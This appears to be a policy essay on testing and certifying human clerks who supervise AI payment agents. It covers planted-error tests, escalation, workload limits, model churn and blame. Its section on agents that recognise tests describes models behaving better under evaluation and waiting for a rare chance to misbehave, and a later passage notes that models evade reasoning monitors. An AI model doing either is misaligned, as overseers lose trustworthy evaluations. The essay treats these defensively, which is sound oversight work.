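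The employer keeps the log for 18 months so that it still exists if auditors don't find a fraud until the end of the next financial year.

For the detection test, each clerk works for ten days and sees 2,000 payments. Among them, the tester plants ten payments to a fraudster and ten errors of other kinds, so that clerks don't learn to check only bank details. If the misses are independent, missing 12 or fewer of 200 shows a catch rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. If the true catch rate is 95%, the product has about an 80% chance of passing. The minimum for individual clerks prevents a good average from hiding very poor individual results, which can happen in the EU's drowsiness test.

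The limit on false rejections stops clerks from passing the detection test by holding every payment. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) also closes this loophole in its mathematical model of checking. With 200 payments a day, the 2% limit allows about four needless holds.

The requirement to change task after 50 reviews is based on Anthropic's experiment, in which people refused far fewer dangerous commands after 50 or more requests. That experiment cannot show that 50 is the right number for invoices. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends rotating supervisors to protect their attention and training them to recognise signs of fatigue.

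If the stop works in all 299 trials, they would show with 95% confidence that it works at least 99% of the time. That many trials would be excessive if each needed a person, but software can run them overnight on a copy of the system.

The escalation sequence starts when an automatic check flags a payment and the clerk does not respond.

| Time since the alert | What the software does |
| --- | --- |
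| 5 minutes | Adds a sound to the alert on the clerk's screen |
| 10 minutes | Alerts a second trained person |
| 15 minutes | Puts the agents into the safe state and blocks all payments |
| Second stop on the same day | Keeps the agents off until a manager has found out why nobody answered |

The agents stop after 15 minutes and small payments wait 30 minutes before going out, so a payment flagged in its first 15 minutes cannot go out while the clerk is at lunch. The software also checks for a clerk who answers by reflex. After ten approvals in a row of under five seconds each, it asks for a fact from the supplier's file. If the clerk answers wrong, the next payments go to the second person.

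The safe state favours caution over speed. Designers of self-driving cars made the same choice because the cars cannot fully capture the complexity of human situations, according to *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares such cars with AI agents.

It takes roughly 5,000 invoices, the number in clause 9, to have an 80% chance of noticing that the error rate has doubled from 0.5% to 1%. Quarterly reporting serves systemic oversight, in which people study results over many cases and then change the system or the job (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). To find real errors, each of the software company's 100 customers has an auditor recheck 130 randomly chosen payments from the clerk's queue every quarter. At ten minutes per payment, this takes about 22 hours per customer. Together the customers recheck 13,000 payments, of which about 65 will be wrong.

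### One task or many

Driving is much the same task for every driver, so regulators can apply research on glances to all drivers. Agents prepare payments, write software and rank job applicants, and nobody has found a measure of supervisors' attention that predicts harm across these tasks. A critic could reasonably conclude that the driver rules are no help in writing requirements for supervising agents.

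| | Driving with assistance | Supervising agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Similar for every driver | Different in every office |
| Evidence independent of the system | The road | Records that the supervisor has to open |
| Known link between attention and harm | Looks away of over two seconds at least double the risk of a crash or near-crash | None that holds across tasks |
| Time to act | Seconds | Seconds to days, depending on the design |
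| Safe state | A stopped car | Different for each task |
| Testing with real errors | Dangerous on public roads | Cheap and safe for many tasks |

The last row contains the best reply. Regulators rely on gaze partly because they cannot put a stopped lorry in front of thousands of motorists to see who brakes. An accounts office can test its reviewers every day with planted invoices, so it does not need a proven link between where reviewers look and what the office loses. The draft uses time per review only to trigger a question, and it does not use gaze.

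But the reply works only where someone knows the right answer. As Langer and colleagues point out, fairness has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy all at once, so testers may disagree about whether a ranking of job applicants contains an error. Each task also needs its own planted errors and pass marks, which would require many narrow rules.

A general licence for supervising agents would be a poor substitute. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the result suggests that a supervisor of payment agents most needs to know about payments.

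### A new model every five weeks

RDW spent more than 18 months assessing Tesla's system before approving it. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September, an update on *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on 7 October and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. A software company that adopted each release would change models about every five weeks. Switching can also save money. Willison (2026) reports in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less than GPT-6 Astra.

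Vehicle regulators can already handle changes without starting again each time. Under UNECE's regulation on driver assistance, the manufacturer notifies the authority of every modification to an approved type. The authority can then extend the approval, ask for further tests or require a new approval. An identification number links the software to the approval. Clause 9 similarly applies approval to the whole arrangement of agents, screen, limits and clerk, and requires new tests only when a change affects how people supervise.

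Accuracy alone is a bad guide to whether the review work stays within the workload limit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability of 76%, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. For 600 invoices at 90 seconds each, the first share would take up 84% of the clerk's day and the second 63%. Switching from the second system to the first could therefore break the limit with almost no change in accuracy.

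The full test takes 200 working days of clerks' time. At €200 a day, it costs €40,000, or €400,000 a year for ten tests. A company with 100 customers would have to charge each of them €4,000 a year, which is bearable, but one with ten customers would have to charge each €40,000, so the draft favours large suppliers. Testing also delays the release of a better model by two weeks. If the old model has a dangerous fault, the company should be able to replace it at once, provided that a person reviews every payment until the new model's test is over.

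### Agents that recognise a test

A test of an AI model is informative only if the model behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did. In a September addition to the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI had already warned that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Volkswagen's diesel software similarly detected emissions tests and changed how the engine ran, but an AI model can come to behave differently under test without anyone deliberately programming it to.

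The draft is partly protected against agents that recognise tests, because it tests the clerk, and the tester plants errors only after the agents have finished. The check of a new model on past invoices lacks this protection, since an agent could notice that all the dates are old and work more carefully than usual.

Auditors can look for this by comparing error rates in the test and in real work. The 13,000 payments they recheck each quarter are enough to reveal a model that makes twice as many errors in real work as in the test, but not an agent that behaves perfectly for months and then misuses one rare opportunity. The firm has to guard against that with limits that hold whatever the agent does, such as the €20,000 ceiling and the block on outgoing payments. These limits must be in software that the agents cannot change.

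### High scores and poor checking

Firms will try to score well, and some ways of doing so are harmless. For example, a software company might design a screen that shows old and new bank details side by side. But firms might also use harmful methods, such as a software company learning which forgeries the testers favour and highlighting only those, or an employer giving its clerk fewer payments on days when it expects an inspection.

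People also improve at a test by taking it. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results halfway through the experiment, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. The order of the tasks varied, so easier tasks do not explain the rise. Participants may have checked better, or they may only have learned to expect hidden defects. Better checking would reduce losses in an office, but the expectation of defects might wear off once the test was over.

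Random choice and an independent tester make gaming harder, but the audits of real payments are the main defence. If clerks catch 95% of planted frauds but only 70% of the real errors that auditors find, the certificate should lapse until the company plants better errors. With 65 real errors a quarter, the measured catch rate for real errors has a margin of about ten percentage points, so the comparison would expose large gaps between the two rates but miss small ones.

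Regulators can also start by requiring features that developers have little commercial reason to provide, as Feng and colleagues recommend. For example, many developers voluntarily show an agent's reasoning, but few show whether its sandbox is still secure. In an accounts office, the seller will probably build a clear screen without being told to, but has less reason to limit the clerk's workload, because a limit makes the product less attractive.

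### When the agent knows more than the clerk

An agent may become so capable that its supervisor cannot judge its work. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises Article 14 for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and halt or reverse its actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who stop doing a task lose the skills they need to check it. One participant interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their own coding skills were "getting rusty".

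For invoices, this is less serious than it sounds, because the clerk doesn't have to read as fast as the agents or understand how they work. The clerk can compare an account number with the supplier's file just as easily when a very capable agent has prepared the payment. Many other results are also easier to check than to produce, such as a timetable in which no two trains may use the same track at once.

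The objection is right where checking the work is as hard as doing it. A supervisor who cannot follow a long piece of legal analysis will approve or reject it based on how much they trust the agent. The draft requirement cannot fix this, but its test can reveal some of these cases. Supervisors who can't find the planted errors fail, and the firm may no longer present them as a safeguard. The test would still not cover errors too subtle for the testers to plant.

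Automatic checks can help a weak supervisor, but they can also hide how weak the supervisor has become. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* treats evidence from people and from software as parts of one sum:

miss rate = Φ(*a* − *b*√(baseline evidence + human evidence + automatic evidence))

Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability, *a* depends on the permitted false-alarm rate, and *b* is the size of the error. The table uses made-up values: a false-alarm rate of 5% (so *a* = 1.645), *b* = 1, baseline evidence of 1 and automatic evidence of 5.

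| | Errors missed while the automatic check works | Errors missed while it is down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Practised clerk (human evidence 3) | 9% | 36% |
| Clerk whose skill has faded (human evidence 1) | 16% | 59% |

When the automatic check is working, the loss of skill raises the miss rate by only seven percentage points, and the office may not notice. The loss becomes obvious when the check fails, which is when the firm needs the clerk most. The employer should therefore run some planted-error tests with the automatic checks switched off, and hold all payments until the test is over.

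### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and the news coverage of them. She coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people assign responsibility to a human who had little control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

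A certificate could make this worse. After a large fraud, the software company could argue that clerks caught 95% of planted frauds in the test, so this clerk must have been careless. Gaube and colleagues warn that individual supervisors can become scapegoats for designers or organisations. Green's criticism of oversight policies also applies, since a certificate may reassure people about a system they should have rejected.

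The figures in the certificate are a good answer to the software company. Suppose one real error a day reaches the clerk, who works 230 days a year. At a catch rate of 95%, the clerk will miss 11 or 12 errors a year while performing at the certified level. So one missed fraud is not evidence of carelessness, and the company knew when it sold the product that such misses would happen.

The draft also needs a rule about responsibility. Unless the clerk acted dishonestly, losses from a missed error should fall on the employer or the software company, depending on whether either broke a clause. The log would help decide this, for instance by showing that the clerk had 350 payments to review that day. Without such a rule, the log would mainly help the employer blame the clerk.

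*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) gives a way to estimate how much responsibility a person really has for a decision made with an automatic aid. It takes into account how well the person and the aid can each tell the two kinds of case apart. Such an estimate could stop a firm from exaggerating its clerk's role, but a court should use it carefully, because someone may contribute little to a decision and still have been negligent.

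### Other ways to control agents

Supervision is only one way to prevent harm from agents, and for many uses it is not the best one.

| Approach | Fits best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on what agents may do alone | Actions that are hard to reverse and easy to define, such as large payments or deleting data | Allows harm within the limits, including many small losses |
| Automatic monitors | Work too fast or plentiful for people to read, such as commands from coding agents | May miss the same errors as the agent, and agents may learn to evade them |
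| Management-based rules | Varied work in which firms know the risks better than the regulator does | A firm can write a good plan without following it |
| Liability | Harm that victims notice, can prove and can get compensation for | Comes after the harm, and fails if victims never learn what happened |
| Performance-tested supervision | Frequent, similar decisions with errors that a tester can plant | Expensive, and needs a separate test for each task |

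Limits should come first, because they work even if the clerk is asleep and the agent is deceptive. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that reviewing an AI system's decisions is not enough, and that firms must use technical means to restrict what the system can do. It notes that in data protection law, using an AI system without such restrictions has counted as a breach of the firm's duty. But a tight limit also removes much of an agent's usefulness. For example, an agent that may spend only €50 without asking can do little harm, but it also doesn't save much work.

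Automatic monitors suit software development, but regulators should test them with planted errors too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests AI overseers this way and examines how an agent's written account of its steps affects how readily they reject its work. Models can evade monitors that read their reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra was better at this than its predecessor in some tests, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

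Management-based rules work better for a consultancy whose agents do a different job every week, because a tester could not prepare planted errors for each job. The regulator can still ask the firm for evidence that its plan works. These rules also suit small firms that could not afford a test with 20 clerks.

Liability protects the wholesaler's suppliers reasonably well. A supplier notices when its money doesn't arrive, has an invoice to prove the debt and can sue a firm that has assets. The wholesaler bears most of the other losses itself, so a regulator has little reason to impose the whole draft on an ordinary accounts office. An insurer or a large customer might ask for it instead. The case for mandatory tests is stronger for agents that pay out welfare benefits, because the people harmed by an error did not choose the system and may be unable to wait for a correction.

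Hiring needs a combination of approaches. Rejected applicants seldom find out that an agent misread their qualifications, so few of them will sue. A tester could plant applications in which the agent has overlooked a required certificate and count how many of these errors the recruiter catches. It is harder to judge whether the agent's ranking is fair. For that, a regulator would have to require the firm to state its definition of fairness, publish the results for different groups and take responsibility for them.
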